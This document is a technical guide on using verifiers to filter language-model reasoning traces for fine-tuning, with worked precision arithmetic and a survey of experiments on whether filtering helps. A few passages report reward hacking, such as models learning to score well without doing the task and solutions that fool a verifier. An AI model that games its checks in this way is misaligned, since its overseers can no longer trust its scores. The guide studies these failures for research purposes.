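# Choosing a verifier to filter reasoning traces for model training

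## What a verifier does when it filters reasoning traces

A reasoning trace is the text a language model writes to reach an answer, including the answer itself. To use traces as training data, a developer has one model, the generator, produce them in bulk, then trains a model further to produce similar text. This further training on chosen examples is called supervised fine-tuning. The model being trained is sometimes the generator itself. When it is a different model, practitioners call the generator the teacher and the other model the student.

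Generators make mistakes, so many developers put a check between the generator and the training run and keep only the traces that pass. Any procedure that accepts, rejects or scores a trace counts as a verifier, from a comparison of two numbers to a second language model that reads every line. Verifiers err too, and whatever they wrongly accept goes straight into the training data. (Whether filtering improves the trained model is a separate matter from whether the filter sorts traces correctly.)

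### From questions to a training set

The process starts with a set of questions, usually ones whose answers the developer can check against a reference answer, with a set of tests or by some other means. The generator attempts each question several times, and the attempts differ because it picks each word partly at random. The verifier then checks the attempts and keeps those that pass, a step called rejection sampling. The developer uses the attempts that pass for supervised fine-tuning.

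*Beyond Rejection Sampling* (2026) follows typical settings for mathematics. It uses two teacher models and 16 attempts per question, and labels each attempt correct or incorrect by whether its final answer exactly matches the reference. Questions with no correct attempt drop out of training, so filtering traces also removes the hardest questions.

Most pipelines also need a rule for choosing among traces when several pass for the same question, and this rule affects the training set just as the check itself does. In *Reasoning Reranking with Semantic IDs as the Sole Item Representation* (2026), on models that rank items, a frozen model produces eight responses per question and the verifier keeps only the first that passes. *Zephyrus-R1* (2026), on models that answer weather questions by running code, keeps up to two traces per question, giving priority to those with fewer execution errors,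 then fewer turns, then shorter text.

Some developers then repeat the process with the newly trained model as the generator. *Never Stop Thinking* (2026) reports two rounds of this for a conversational agent under strict automatic checks. The first round kept 221 of 1,320 episodes, and the second kept 291 of a pool of 2,640.

### Where the method came from

In *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*, Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues at OpenAI (2021) trained a verifier for grade-school arithmetic problems. They sampled 100 solutions per training problem, labelled each one solely by whether it reached the right final answer, and trained a second model to predict that label. On new problems, the verifier ranked 100 candidate solutions and returned the best, which improved results by roughly as much as a thirtyfold increase in model size. They did not use the verifier to choose training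 data for the generator, but sampling many solutions and sorting them by final answer can also be used for that purpose.

The training loop came five months later, in March 2022. In *STaR*, Zelikman, Wu and colleagues (2022) started with GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, and a prompt containing ten worked examples. The model produced one trace per question. They kept the traces that ended in the correct answer, fine-tuned on those, generated new traces with the improved model, and repeated this until performance stopped rising. Each round of fine-tuning restarted from the original GPT-J, which limited overfitting.

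A loop of this kind stalls because questions the model never solves contribute nothing to training. Zelikman and colleagues addressed this by showing the model the correct answer, asking for steps leading to it, and then deleting the hint from the training example. On CommonsenseQA, a set of five-way multiple-choice questions, this raised the share of training questions in use from 69.7% to 86.7%. Accuracy reached 72.5%, against 60.0% for the same model fine-tuned to give answers without any steps. This comparison measures the whole method and can't isolate the filter's effect, because neither model was trained on unfiltered traces.

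By 2025 the same step was producing data on a large scale. For *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the Chinese company DeepSeek sampled several responses per prompt from a partly trained version of its model and kept only the correct ones, about 600,000 in all. It used rules to judge most of the easily checked answers. For others, it used an earlier model, DeepSeek-V3, to compare the response with the reference. DeepSeek also removed traces that mixed languages or contained long paragraphs, because they were hard to read.

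The method remains in use. *Hy-Embodied-VLM-1.0* (2026), Tencent's report on a model that interprets images for robots, describes generating four traces per question and filtering them. To pass, a trace's answer must score above a threshold against the reference, and a language model must judge its reasoning coherent and grounded in the image. The filter also gives preference to questions on which the retained traces agree. About a million traces passed.

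### Four things to compare a trace with

An answer checker compares the final answer with a reference answer and ignores the steps. *Aligning Language Models with Selective Prediction* (2026) uses three common versions: an exact match of strings, a program that recognises equivalent mathematical expressions, and a small language model that receives the question, the reference and the proposed answer and replies yes or no. (There they supply rewards and test scores, but each could filter a training set without modification.)

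An executable check runs something and compares the result with a required one. It may run a program against unit tests, inspect the state of an environment after an agent has acted in it, or pass a formal proof to a proof checker. Besides checking the answer, *Zephyrus-R1* applies a check of this type by confirming that the server logged at least one call to the tool the question requires.

A learned verifier is a model trained on traces already labelled for quality. It scores new traces without a reference answer, so in effect it compares them with the patterns that separated good traces from bad ones in its training data. The survey *Trust but Verify!* (V, Rathee and Anand, 2025) distinguishes outcome verifiers, which give one judgement on the solution, from process verifiers, which score it step by step.

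In self-verification, the model that generates the traces also evaluates them. A developer can prompt the model to check a solution, or sample many solutions and accept those whose answer agrees with the majority. Both methods rely only on the model's own output, so no outside source can correct an error that the model makes consistently.

### The arithmetic of a filter

A verifier can wrongly accept a bad trace, which is a false positive, or wrongly reject a good one, which is a false negative. Its acceptance rate is the share of all traces that it accepts. Its precision is the share of accepted traces that are good, which matters most for the training set.

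Precision depends on three quantities. Let p be the share of good traces among everything the generator produces, TPR (the true positive rate) the share of good traces that the verifier accepts, and FPR (the false positive rate) the share of bad traces that it accepts. Then

precision = p·TPR / (p·TPR + (1 − p)·FPR)

and the denominator is the acceptance rate. Take a verifier that accepts 90% of good traces and 5% of bad ones, and give it 1,000 traces on fairly easy questions and 1,000 on hard ones.

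| | Easier questions (p = 0.6) | Harder questions (p = 0.1) |
|---|---|---|
| Good traces produced | 600 | 100 |
| Good traces accepted | 540 | 90 |
| Bad traces accepted | 20 | 45 |
| All traces accepted | 560 | 135 |
| Precision | 96.4% | 66.7% |

The verifier is identical in both columns, but on hard questions there are more bad traces for it to wrongly accept and fewer good ones, so a third of the traces it accepts are bad. Pooling the columns hides this. The combined set of 695 traces has a precision of 90.6%, yet 45 of its 65 bad traces come from the hard questions, which supply under a fifth of the data.

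The formula can also be written as odds, with the ratio of good to bad accepted traces equal to p/(1 − p) multiplied by TPR/FPR. Here TPR/FPR is 18, which turns odds of 1 to 9 into 2 to 1. Lowering FPR would help more here than raising TPR. On the hard questions, raising TPR from 0.90 to 1.00 would lift precision only to 69.0%, while halving FPR to 0.025 would lift it to 80%.

Sampling more attempts per question raises the chance that the verifier accepts a bad trace. Suppose the generator cannot solve a question and the verifier's errors on it are independent of one another. With an FPR of 0.05, the chance that at least one bad trace gets through in N attempts is 1 − 0.95ᴺ, which is 19% for 4 attempts, 56% for 16, and 96% for 64. A developer who samples heavily to cover hard questions will therefore see coverage rise whether or not the generator can solve them.

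### Right answers and valid reasoning

A "good" trace in this arithmetic could mean one with the right answer or, more strictly, one with both the right answer and valid reasoning. A verifier's error rates can be very different under the two definitions. Cobbe and colleagues already used "false positives" for solutions that reach the right answer through flawed reasoning.

Multiple-choice questions make the gap easy to see. Zelikman and colleagues point out that with five options a guess is right about 20% of the time, and that simple heuristics such as similarity of meaning raise this to about 30% without any reasoning. An answer checker that never misreads an answer has an FPR of zero by the weaker definition. If we instead require valid reasoning, and assume that valid traces always reach the right answer while all the others guess at random, its FPR is 0.20. Out of 1,000 traces at p =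 0.1, the checker accepts 100 valid traces and 180 lucky ones, a precision of 36%.

When Zelikman and colleagues made the generator's sampling more random to collect more traces, more traces reached correct answers through incorrect reasoning. On arithmetic, where the model writes out its working digit by digit, the working became meaningless and the model stopped improving.

A verifier can also select for sound reasoning after checking answers, but the remaining traces may differ too little to rank. *Verdicts Without Annotated Evidence* (2026) first rejected traces with the wrong verdict on a document, then ranked the rest by how well their quotations matched the source. The ranking separated candidates on 21.8% of the questions covered. On 70.6%, the remaining traces tied, usually because every quotation was already word-perfect, and a preset order of preference decided between them. A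 verbatim quotation is also only weak evidence that the argument built on it holds. More generally, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026) write in *A Primer in Post-Training Reasoning Data* that the visible steps may rationalise an answer the model reached in some other way.

### Errors that leave no mark

Some verifier errors are easy to notice. If a software update breaks the code that extracts final answers, the acceptance rate collapses and somebody investigates. Silent failures leave the pipeline's own figures, such as the acceptance rate, looking normal. False positives tend to be silent because an accepted bad trace counts as a success in every total. False negatives can also be silent. V and colleagues give the example of a rule that fails to treat "2 hours" and "120 minutes" as the same answer, which makes the question look slightly harder on a dashboard.

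The acceptance rate cannot reveal such errors because it depends on the quality of both the generator and the verifier. In the example above, the hard questions had an acceptance rate of 13.5% and a precision of 66.7%. A generator with p = 0.15 and a verifier with TPR 0.90 and no false positives would also produce an acceptance rate of 13.5%, but with a precision of 100%. In *Zephyrus-R1*, the same acceptance conditions passed 31.7% of traces from a 4-billion-parameter model and 55.0% from a 27-billion-parameter model. The larger model is probably better at the task, as the paper concludes, but the two percentages alone cannot rule out that its bad traces are also more likely to pass. Checking this requires examining a sample of traces independently of the verifier.

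### A filter and a reward

The same check can serve in reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which an automatic check scores each new attempt and training shifts the model towards whatever scores well. The two uses are close relatives. Zelikman and colleagues write the objective of reinforcement learning as the expected number of correct answers, whose gradient is

∇J = Σ E[ 1(ŷ = y) · ∇ log p(ŷ, r̂ | x) ]

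where x is a question, r̂ the steps, ŷ the model's answer and y the reference. The factor 1(ŷ = y) equals one when the answers match and zero otherwise, so wrong traces contribute nothing. That is precisely what a filter does.

Single-round filtering and reinforcement learning differ in how often the traces are renewed. In a single round of filtering, the generator is frozen. Its bad traces contain mistakes it was already prone to make, and the verifier accepts some of them. Under reinforcement learning, the model changes in response to the verifier, so any bad habit that earns a reward becomes more frequent in the next batch. DeepSeek trained DeepSeek-R1-Zero, the predecessor of R1, for 10,400 steps, with new attempts arriving in batches of 8,192. It used no neural reward models for reasoning tasks in that run because it had observed that they are open to reward hacking, in which the model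 in training learns to score well without doing the task well. This evidence comes from reinforcement learning, so a learned verifier that fails there may still be serviceable as a one-time filter.

Heavy selection can exploit a verifier's errors even without any training. When Cobbe and colleagues used their verifier to choose the best solution from larger and larger sets, accuracy rose up to 400 candidates and then began to fall, which they attribute to solutions that fool the verifier. A developer who keeps only the top-scoring trace out of hundreds applies the same kind of selection pressure.

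Repeated rounds of filtering make the two uses more alike. In the hard-question example, the verifier accepts 90 good traces and 45 bad ones. If it always gives the same verdict on the same kind of trace, and the next model reproduced exactly that mixture, every one of the new model's traces would pass. The acceptance rate would rise from 13.5% to 100% while precision stayed at 66.7%. Further rounds would not remove the remaining errors, because the FPR on the new model's bad traces would be 1. Real fine-tuning reproduces the mixture less exactly, but the effect is in the same direction, and the rising acceptance rate looks like rapid progress on a dashboard.

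Restarting each round from the original model, as in *STaR*, prevents some of the accumulation of errors, but errors can still carry over through the training data. This can happen even with a single round. Tencent ran only one cycle for *Hy-Embodied-VLM-1.0* and retrained from the pre-trained model, but the generator had just been trained by reinforcement learning on the same reward that the filter then applied to its answers. If the generator had learned to exploit a flaw in that reward, the resulting answers would pass the answer check, and only the language model's reading of the steps or disagreement among the samples could have caught them.

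## Does filtering improve the trained model?

A verifier is worth building only if training on the traces it accepts produces a better model than training on the whole pool or a random sample of it. Developers should check this before comparing verifiers. Since 2025, several groups have trained models on filtered and unfiltered versions of the same data, and their results are much less favourable to filtering than its popularity suggests.

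### The OpenThoughts experiments

OpenThoughts is an open project that builds training data for reasoning models. In *Data Recipes for Reasoning Models*, Guha, Marten and colleagues (2025) report more than 1,000 experiments, most of which change one step of the project's data pipeline at a time. To test filtering, they had DeepSeek-R1 write 63,200 answers per subject, 16 to a question. For each filter, they sampled 31,600 of the answers that passed, trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a 7-billion-parameter model, on that sample, and averaged its scores over eight benchmarks in maths, code and science. For comparison, they also trained the model on two unfiltered sets, one of 31,600 answers chosen at random and one of all 63,200.

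The columns below give the subject of the training data. Every score is the average over all eight benchmarks, with a standard error of 0.4 or 0.5.

| Answers kept | Maths data | Code data | Science data |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 63,200 | 41.9 | 42.2 | 38.3 |
| 31,600 at random | 41.6 | 39.8 | 36.5 |
| 31,600 that agree with the majority | 41.0 | 41.3 | 35.7 |
| 31,600 that GPT-4o-mini judges correct | 40.0 | 40.7 | 35.6 |

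For maths, random selection scored higher than all seven filters. For code, seven of the eight filters scored higher than random selection, but none clearly beat the full set. Guha and colleagues dropped answer filtering from their pipeline for that reason. The full set is the right baseline for someone who has already paid to generate the traces. However, it is twice the size of each filtered set, so the comparison mixes the effect of filtering with the effect of dataset size.

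The standard errors come from repeating the evaluation, so they don't include variation between training runs. Another step of the same study gives a rough idea of that variation. Guha and colleagues trained on 31,600 unfiltered answers from the same teacher, again with 16 per question, and scored 40.1 for maths and 41.3 for code. Random selection at the filtering step scored 41.6 and 39.8, which is 1.5 points higher in maths and 1.5 points lower in code. The recipes are nearly the same, except that the randomly selected sets should cover about twice as many questions. GPT verification trailed random selection by 1.6 points in maths, only slightly more than the difference between these two recipes.

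The judge was also weak. GPT-4o-mini graded answers from a much stronger model, and it was given the question but no reference answer. Without its error rates, we can't tell whether training on correct answers didn't help or the judge was bad at identifying them.

### Verified and unverified versions of an older dataset

In an earlier release, OpenThoughts-114K, a model judged the maths answers and unit tests checked the code, but the science answers were not checked. Guha and colleagues later trained models on the dataset with and without this verification. It lowered the average score from 45.0 to 41.9 at 7 billion parameters but raised it from 62.1 to 64.5 at 32 billion.

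The breakdown by subject makes it hard to conclude from two pairs of runs that a larger student gains more from clean data. Science scores changed the most at both sizes, falling from 46.9 to 41.9 in the smaller model and rising from 60.5 to 63.7 in the larger. Nobody had verified the science traces in either version of the dataset, so these changes must have come indirectly, through the dataset's size or mix of subjects, or from chance in training.

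Guha and colleagues also removed proof questions from the dataset, because a check on numerical answers handles proofs badly. They report that this lowered the average score by 5.6 points, but their table shows a fall of 2.5 points, from 41.9 to 39.4. The subject averages in the table also work out to 39.4, so the table is probably right. The 5.6 may come from comparing 39.4 with the *unverified* model's 45.0. Code accounts for practically all of the loss, falling from 21.8 to 15.2, with a standard error of 2.9 on the lower figure. Maths fell by only 1.6, which is within the noise, so the experiment is weak evidence on whether a maths dataset needs its proofs.

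A further test replaced the model judge with Math-Verify, a rule-based tool for extracting and comparing mathematical answers. The student's score dropped from 44.0% to 22.7% on AIME 2025, a 30-question competition paper, and from 89.0% to 82.2% on the MATH500 problem set. But Math-Verify kept 83,000 examples and the judge kept 114,000, so the stricter check, the smaller dataset or both could have caused the drops. The scores also depend on which program extracts the student's answers. With an older program, the student trained on the Math-Verify data scored 55.0% on MATH500 instead of 82.2%.

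In the code experiment, GPT-4o-mini wrote a unit test for each Python answer in a pool of 45,000 examples. Guha and colleagues then trained one model on 16,000 examples whose Python answers had passed and another on 16,000 taken at random. The model trained on the random set scored higher on all three coding benchmarks, by 2.5, 1.3 and 3.1 points. The quality of the unit tests is unknown, as is that of the maths judge.

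### When failing code trained the better model

In *OpenCodeReasoning*, Ahmad, Narenthiran and colleagues at NVIDIA (2025) checked 445,618 DeepSeek-R1 solutions to competitive programming problems using the tests that came with the problems, and 151,251 passed. They trained a 14-billion-parameter model separately on the passing solutions, an equal number of failing ones, and the whole collection.

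| Training set | Solutions | LiveCodeBench | CodeContests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything | 445,618 | 54.1 | 16.59 |
| Passing only | 151,251 | 47.0 | 15.34 |
| Failing only | 151,251 | 52.3 | 15.53 |

On LiveCodeBench, a benchmark of recent programming problems, the model trained on failing solutions scored 5.3 points higher than the one trained on passing solutions. On CodeContests, the gap was only 0.2 points. The two training sets were the same size, so size can't explain either result.

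Ahmad and colleagues looked at which questions each set covered and found that the failing solutions belonged to harder ones. The experiment therefore compares wrong answers to hard questions with right answers to easier ones. It says nothing about whether a right answer to a given question teaches less than a wrong one. It does show that a filter can do more damage through its choice of questions than it does good through its choice of answers. (The tests themselves can also err, and did so under a cap on how many ran per problem, which is a matter for executable checks.)

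### Small gains that may be noise

Two studies from 2026 come closer to the result a developer would hope for. In *Terminal-Universe*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a 27-billion-parameter model to carry out command-line tasks. Another agent had written an automatic test for each task. Some tasks used one codebase, and in a harder set the agent had to change one codebase by drawing on another.

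| Tasks | Filter | Traces | Score on Terminal-Bench 2.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One codebase | None | 35,100 | 56.0 ± 3.3 |
| One codebase | Passing only | 25,400 | 56.4 ± 2.6 |
| Two codebases | None | 7,100 | 53.2 ± 2.1 |
| Two codebases | Passing only | 3,500 | 55.4 ± 2.7 |

The results of Wu and colleagues only weakly support their conclusion that filtering matters more for harder tasks. The gain was larger on the harder dataset (2.2 points, compared with 0.4), but neither gain exceeds its uncertainty, which is given as the spread over six evaluation runs. If we read that spread as a standard deviation, the more generous reading, the 2.2-point gain is about 1.6 standard errors, below the usual threshold of two. The results better support filtering as a way to save training time, since it halved the harder dataset without any visible harm.

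*Governance Records as Supervision* (Salas, 2026) reports the most careful test of whether cleaner training examples help. The task was to repair plans in Blocksworld, a toy block-stacking problem where a program called VAL can check whether a plan works. A 14-billion-parameter model in its slower "thinking" mode had produced 52 well-formed plans for 24 cases. Salas made three training sets from these plans, each with one plan per case. VAL picked the plans for one set, the model itself picked them for another, and the third set's plans were picked at random. He then trained the same model on each set to answer without thinking first.

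On 160 new cases, the three sets led to 102, 69 and 55 working plans, up from one before training. These results favored verification by a wide margin, but the advantage was less consistent when Salas repeated the training with eight new random seeds. VAL's choices did clearly better than the model's own choices with two seeds, clearly worse with one, and about the same with five (p = 0.37). They did clearly better than the random well-formed plans with four seeds and about the same with four (p = 0.07), which did not meet the standard he had set in advance.

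These results do not show that verification made no difference. Thirteen of the 24 cases had only one candidate plan, so the training sets could differ in at most eleven plans, and eight seeds can detect only a fairly consistent effect. Training itself clearly helped. In a separate replication that used only plans VAL had accepted, training raised the count from 1 to between 45 and 70 out of 80 with all eight seeds. The wide range is a reason for caution, because only the seed differed between these runs.

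### Why a correct filter can fail to help

*Filtering removes hard questions*, even when the verifier makes no mistakes. In the earlier example of 1,000 traces on easier questions and 1,000 on hard ones, a perfect filter would keep 600 of the easier traces and 100 of the hard ones, so hard questions would fall from half of the data to a seventh. Some would disappear altogether. If the generator solves a question once in twenty attempts, there is a 44% chance that all of its 16 attempts fail.

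*Splicing Hints into Reasoning Traces* (2026) suggests how much a student loses when filtering removes the problems its teacher could not solve. It trained a student on 768 correct traces, one for every problem the teacher could solve unaided. The student scored 59.9% on AIME problems, compared with 60.6% before this training. Students trained on two cleaned-up datasets that also included traces from harder problems, which the teacher had attempted with hints, scored 4.6 and 4.3 points higher. Collecting correct traces for these problems without hints would have taken much more sampling, because the teacher had not solved them unaided. The added traces also made the dataset larger, so difficulty may not account for the whole gain.

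*Filtering shrinks the data*, and the effect on scores depends on what is removed. In the OpenThoughts experiments, halving the data at random lowered scores by 0.3 points for maths, 1.8 for science and 2.4 for code. Wu and colleagues instead doubled a set of 17,600 traces. Adding new environments with new tasks raised the score by 2.8 points, while adding a second solution to each existing task raised it by 0.7. All of these differences are within the uncertainties, but they suggest that losing a task altogether lowers scores more than losing one of several attempts at it.

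In the worst case on record, filtering more than halved the model's score, and the smaller dataset probably doesn't fully explain the drop. *On Data Engineering for Scaling LLM Terminal Capabilities* (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter model on synthetic command-line tasks. The model solved 12.4% of the benchmark when trained on all the traces, 6.7% when trained only on those that ran to completion, and 5.1% when trained only on the successful ones. Keeping only successful traces discarded over half of the data but still left 83,448 traces, and random cuts of that size have not come close to halving a score elsewhere. The paper points to the loss of examples of errors and recovery as well as the loss of volume. It can't separate the two effects because it didn't compare the filtered sets with random samples of the same size.

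*Terminal-World* (2026) tested the effect of filtering more directly. It found that removing failed traces hurt the trained model more than cutting the size of the dataset did, and attributes this to the harder tasks and error correction in the failed traces. Results got worse again when training pushed the model away from the failed traces.

*Filtering adds little when the teacher is strong.* The verifier from the earlier example accepts 90% of good traces and 5% of bad ones. If 90% of the teacher's traces are good, the filter rejects 95 bad traces and 90 good ones out of 1,000, and the share of good traces in the training set rises from 90% to 99.4%. If only half of the teacher's traces are good, it rejects 475 bad ones and 50 good ones, and the share rises from 50% to 94.7%.

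The command-line results also fit this explanation. The teacher passed 72.3% of the tasks in one codebase and 49.2% of those in two, and filtering appeared to help more on the tasks in two. But the results of Ahmad and colleagues don't fit it. Only 34% of the solutions in their collection passed, so the filter removed most of them, yet filtering still made the student worse.

*A trace can teach a useful way of reasoning even when its answer is wrong.* A long attempt at a hard problem may break it into parts, check intermediate results and abandon a bad approach, then make a mistake at the last step. An answer checker rejects the whole trace. *Shape of Thought* (2025) found that training on a stronger model's traces with wrong final answers could beat training on correct solutions written by people. Its explanation is that model-written text is closer to what the student model would produce.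 The comparison doesn't show whether wrong traces teach as much as correct traces from the same model, which a developer needs to know when choosing a filter.

*Hint Tuning* (2026) reports better results from training on all of its roughly 1,000 traces than on only the 421 correct ones. The filtered set was less than half the size, which could explain the difference, but filtering also changed the mix of traces. The standard deviation of trace length fell from about 36,300 tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) to about 8,300, because the rejected traces included the long explorations of difficult problems. Guha and colleagues show how much such passages can matter. They stripped the self-reflection from 12,000 traces without discarding any traces, which cut the average length from 11,600 tokens to 300, and the student's average score fell from 51.4 to 26.3.

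Much the same is true of agents. The survey *Terminal Agents* (2026) warns that keeping only successful traces can remove the failed installations and dead ends from which a model would learn to diagnose and recover. In *Scaling Agentic Data for Long-Horizon Terminal Intelligence* (2026), the instructions for a model that filters traces say that final success or failure does not determine a trace's value for training. One practical answer, which Wu and colleagues used for sessions with several rounds of requests, is to cut failed rounds from the end but keep failures that the agent later repaired. Of the sessions they retained, 69.6% contain a repaired failure.

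Of the four explanations, the loss of hard questions has the best support because it can explain why a failing set beat a passing set of equal size. The result could also be explained by wrong traces being useful as examples. The failing solutions in that experiment were both wrong and about harder questions, so we can only separate the two explanations by comparing passing and failing solutions to the same questions.

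### A fair comparison

None of these experiments alone settles what a filter would do for a new project, but they show what a small trial needs to control. The trial should start from a single pool of traces, with several per question, all from the generator the project will use.

To find out whether correctness itself helps, the developer should keep only the questions with both accepted and rejected traces, then build two training sets with the same fixed number of traces from each question. One set contains only accepted traces, and the other contains traces picked at random, whether accepted or rejected. A third set of only rejected traces is easy to add and shows how much harm they do. The sets should also be close in total length, because accepted traces tend to be shorter and an equal number of them can contain much less text.

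That comparison deliberately leaves out the questions that the generator never solves, so it can't show how losing them affects the trained model. To measure that effect, the developer applies the filter to the whole pool and compares training on the result with training on a random sample of the same size. If the filtered set produces the better model when both sets cover the same questions, but the worse one when they are drawn from the whole pool, the mix of questions is the problem. Accepting fewer traces per easy question or sampling more on hard ones may fix it. Finally, the developer trains on the entire unfiltered pool, because that is what they would use without a verifier.

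Every set needs several training seeds. As a rule of thumb, a test with an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of *d* points needs about

n ≈ 16 · (s/d)²

training runs per set, where *s* is the standard deviation of scores between seeds. If *s* is one point, a two-point gain takes about four runs per set and a one-point gain about sixteen. Repeating the evaluation of a single trained model doesn't count towards this number. Salas is a good model here: he fixed the criteria for success in advance, used the same seeds for the sets he compared, and treated each seed as one observation however many test cases it covered.

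If the budget allows, the student in the trial should be the same size as the one in the final run, because verification seemed to hurt at 7 billion parameters and help at 32 billion. The program that scores the answers has to stay the same throughout. Li and colleagues recommend that anyone who describes a dataset as correct should report how the answers were extracted, the verifier version, the filtering rule and the known failure modes. If these details are missing, a later change to the verifier can undo the trial's result without anyone being able to tell why.

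### Where filtering is most likely to pay

Filtering is most likely to help when the generator fails often and a model can learn little from those failures. *BrowserForge* (2026), which trains agents to use websites, is an example. Its raw traces included failed and incomplete runs, and a model trained on them completed 24.0% of the tasks on a web benchmark. Cleaning the data with a rule-based filter and a model judge raised this to 31.0%, and having another model rewrite the reasoning in a uniform style raised it to 33.3%. Filters only remove traces, so the seven-point gain came despite any loss of data.

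Filtering is also likely to help models that train on their own output, since they usually fail more often than a strong teacher would. Training on unfiltered self-generated code has even made a model worse. *Don't Repeat Yourself* (2026) trained a model on its own solutions to coding problems, with and without a check for correctness. The check improved the success rate of a single attempt on all three benchmarks. It did less for coverage, the chance that at least one of several attempts succeeds. Coverage clearly improved only on DS-1000, a set of data-science problems, where just 689 of 2,500 solutions had passed the check. On the other two benchmarks, about two thirds had passed, and the difference in coverage could be chance. The experiment used one training seed, so it needs repeating, but it suggests that filtering helps a product that shows users a single answer more than a system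 that generates many answers and picks one.

A surplus of traces also helps. If every hard question still has an accepted trace after filtering, the developer loses only repeat attempts, which seem to add little. Some surplus traces will also be poor examples even though their results are correct. *Meta-Task* (2026) started with 5,004 command-line traces that had all passed their tests, and used a language model to reject those of low quality. A 32-billion-parameter model trained on the remaining 3,221 had a success rate 3.3 percentage points higher than one trained on the full set. Loss of data can't explain that improvement, but random variation in training could.

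The case for filtering is weakest when a strong teacher already gets most questions right, when each question has only one or two traces, or when the only verifier within budget is a model less capable than the teacher. The same effort may then improve the trained model more if spent on another part of the pipeline. In the maths experiments of Guha and colleagues, choosing the questions to which a model gave the longest responses, rather than choosing questions at random, raised the average score from 35.2 to 41.9. Replacing DeepSeek-R1 with QwQ-32B as the teacher raised it from 41.6 to 44.2. None of their answer filters for maths beat random selection.

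## Checking final answers against a reference

Comparing the final answer with a reference is the usual first choice of verifier for mathematics, because it takes little compute and hand-written rules almost never accept a wrong answer. When the rules make a mistake, they usually reject a right answer written in an unexpected form.

### From a trace to a verdict

An answer checker first extracts the final answer, usually by finding a marker that the prompt asked the generator to use, such as LaTeX's `\boxed{}` command. It then normalises the answer by removing spaces, dollar signs and other formatting. Finally, it tests whether the result is equivalent to the reference.

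One of the checkers examined in *Where the Verifier Fails* (Xin, 2026) applies three equivalence tests. It compares the final answer with the reference as strings, then as numbers with a relative tolerance of 10⁻⁴, and finally uses SymPy, a Python library for algebra, to test whether the two expressions are equal.

If the reference is 448/15625 and a trace ends in 0.028672, the two answers are equal, but a checker that only compares strings rejects the trace. A numerical test accepts it only if the program evaluates the fraction first. Python's float() function, which converts text to a number, raises an error when given "448/15625", so a checker that treats errors as rejections discards the trace. A symbolic test that reads both answers as exact fractions finds a difference of zero and accepts the trace. If the trace had rounded its answer to 0.0287, the relative difference would be about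 0.001, ten times the tolerance. Whether the rounded answer should count as correct depends on the question.

Parsing errors can also affect the reference. *Skywork Open Reasoner 1 Technical Report* (2025) describes a checker for reinforcement learning that parses the model's answer with Math-Verify and accepts it if the resulting string matches the reference. Otherwise, the checker wraps the reference in `\boxed{}`, because parsing the bare reference could change the expression, and then runs Math-Verify's full comparison.

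*Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of verifier errors, reports that the extraction method alone can shift scores on the MATH benchmark by up to 10 points. The shift was even larger on MATH500 in the OpenThoughts experiments.

### How many right answers the rules reject

The most direct measurements come from Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *From Accuracy to Robustness*. They sampled 1,000 questions from each of four maths datasets, collected model responses, and had GPT-4o label each response by comparing it with the reference. Two people independently labelled 1,000 responses, including some from a general science dataset, and agreed closely with GPT-4o. The table gives the results for three popular rule-based checkers on responses from a 32-billion-parameter reasoning model. Recall, called TPR in the earlier formula, is the share of correct answers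 that the checker accepts.

| Checker | Maths: precision | Maths: recall | General science: precision | General science: recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verl | 1.00 | 0.86 | 1.00 | 0.35 |
| Qwen-Math | 1.00 | 0.92 | 1.00 | 0.58 |
| Math-Verify | 0.99–1.00 | 0.93 | 0.98 | 0.47 |

A training set filtered by any of these checkers would contain almost no wrong answers, but the filter would also discard between 7% and 14% of the right answers in maths and between 42% and 65% in general science. The checkers rejected a larger share of right answers when the generator was stronger. Huang and colleagues explain that stronger models solve complex questions that weaker ones can't, and that the rules often misjudge the answers to those questions. A developer who upgrades the generator can therefore lose a larger share of good traces even if the checker stays the same.

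In *TinyV*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2025) examined how many rejected responses were correct. They generated four responses to each question in Big-Math-RL-Verified, a collection of over 250,000 maths problems, and checked them with Prime Verifier, another rule-based tool. It rejected 226,000 responses that had a properly boxed answer. Two language models compared each of these with the reference and agreed that 87,000 (38.5%) were correct. Xu and colleagues read 200 of the 87,000 and disagreed with the models on only one.

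This 38.5% is the share of rejections that were mistaken. It isn't the share of right answers that the checker rejected, although Xin cites it as a false-negative rate. Four responses to each of 250,000 questions make about a million. If nearly all the responses outside the rejected pile passed, the checker rejected about 10% of the right answers, which is close to what Huang and colleagues found. (If many of the others had no boxed answer, the true rate is higher.)

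The most common cause of the checker's failures was ordinary language in the reference or the response, followed by formatting and then notation, such as an interval in one answer and an inequality in the other. These causes depend on the question as much as on the attempt, so sampling more attempts often doesn't fix the problem. Gupta and Joshi cite a correlation of 0.53 between the checker's failures on eight attempts at the same question (0 means no relation and 1 means complete agreement), though the question's difficulty may explain part of it. The attempts were of the kind used in reinforcement learning.

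Xin tested the checkers by rewriting 4,990 reference answers in ways that cannot change their meaning and counting how many rewrites each checker accepted. The test used no model responses. About 2,000 of the reference answers were synthetic, added to cover rare forms such as sets and intervals. She scored each checker only on the kinds of answer it is meant to handle.

| Checker | Rewrites accepted | Without synthetic answers |
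|---|---|---|
| String comparison after normalising | 95.2% | 87.8% |
| String, number and algebra in turn | 87.3% | 88.3% |
| Math-Verify, default LaTeX setting | 79.9% | 84.1% |
| Math-Verify, plain expressions only | 53.8% | 57.5% |

Xin says that removing the synthetic answers preserves the ranking, but it swaps the top two checkers. The safer conclusion is that configuration matters a great deal, since two settings of the same library disagreed on 49.9% of the rewrites. The percentages don't predict losses on real traces, because models don't write every variant equally often.

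Whitespace and punctuation caused 93.0% of the failures of Math-Verify's default setting, which could accept an expression and then reject the same expression followed by a full stop. A developer can fix many such errors with a few lines of code that run before the comparison. The checker with three tests failed only by crashing, and it was right whenever it returned a verdict. The pipeline should count crashes separately from rejections, because otherwise nobody will know that the parser needs repair.

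The same checker also had a flaw that lets wrong answers into the training data. With a relative tolerance of 10⁻⁴, it accepts 10,001 when the reference is 10,000. Xin found that it rejected every off-by-one answer when the reference was below 10,000 and accepted every one from 10,000 upwards. The error rate was 16.0% across all the test answers, but it could be far higher for counting problems with large answers, where being off by one is a natural mistake. Requiring exact equality whenever the reference is a whole number would remove the flaw.

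### Using a model to compare the answers

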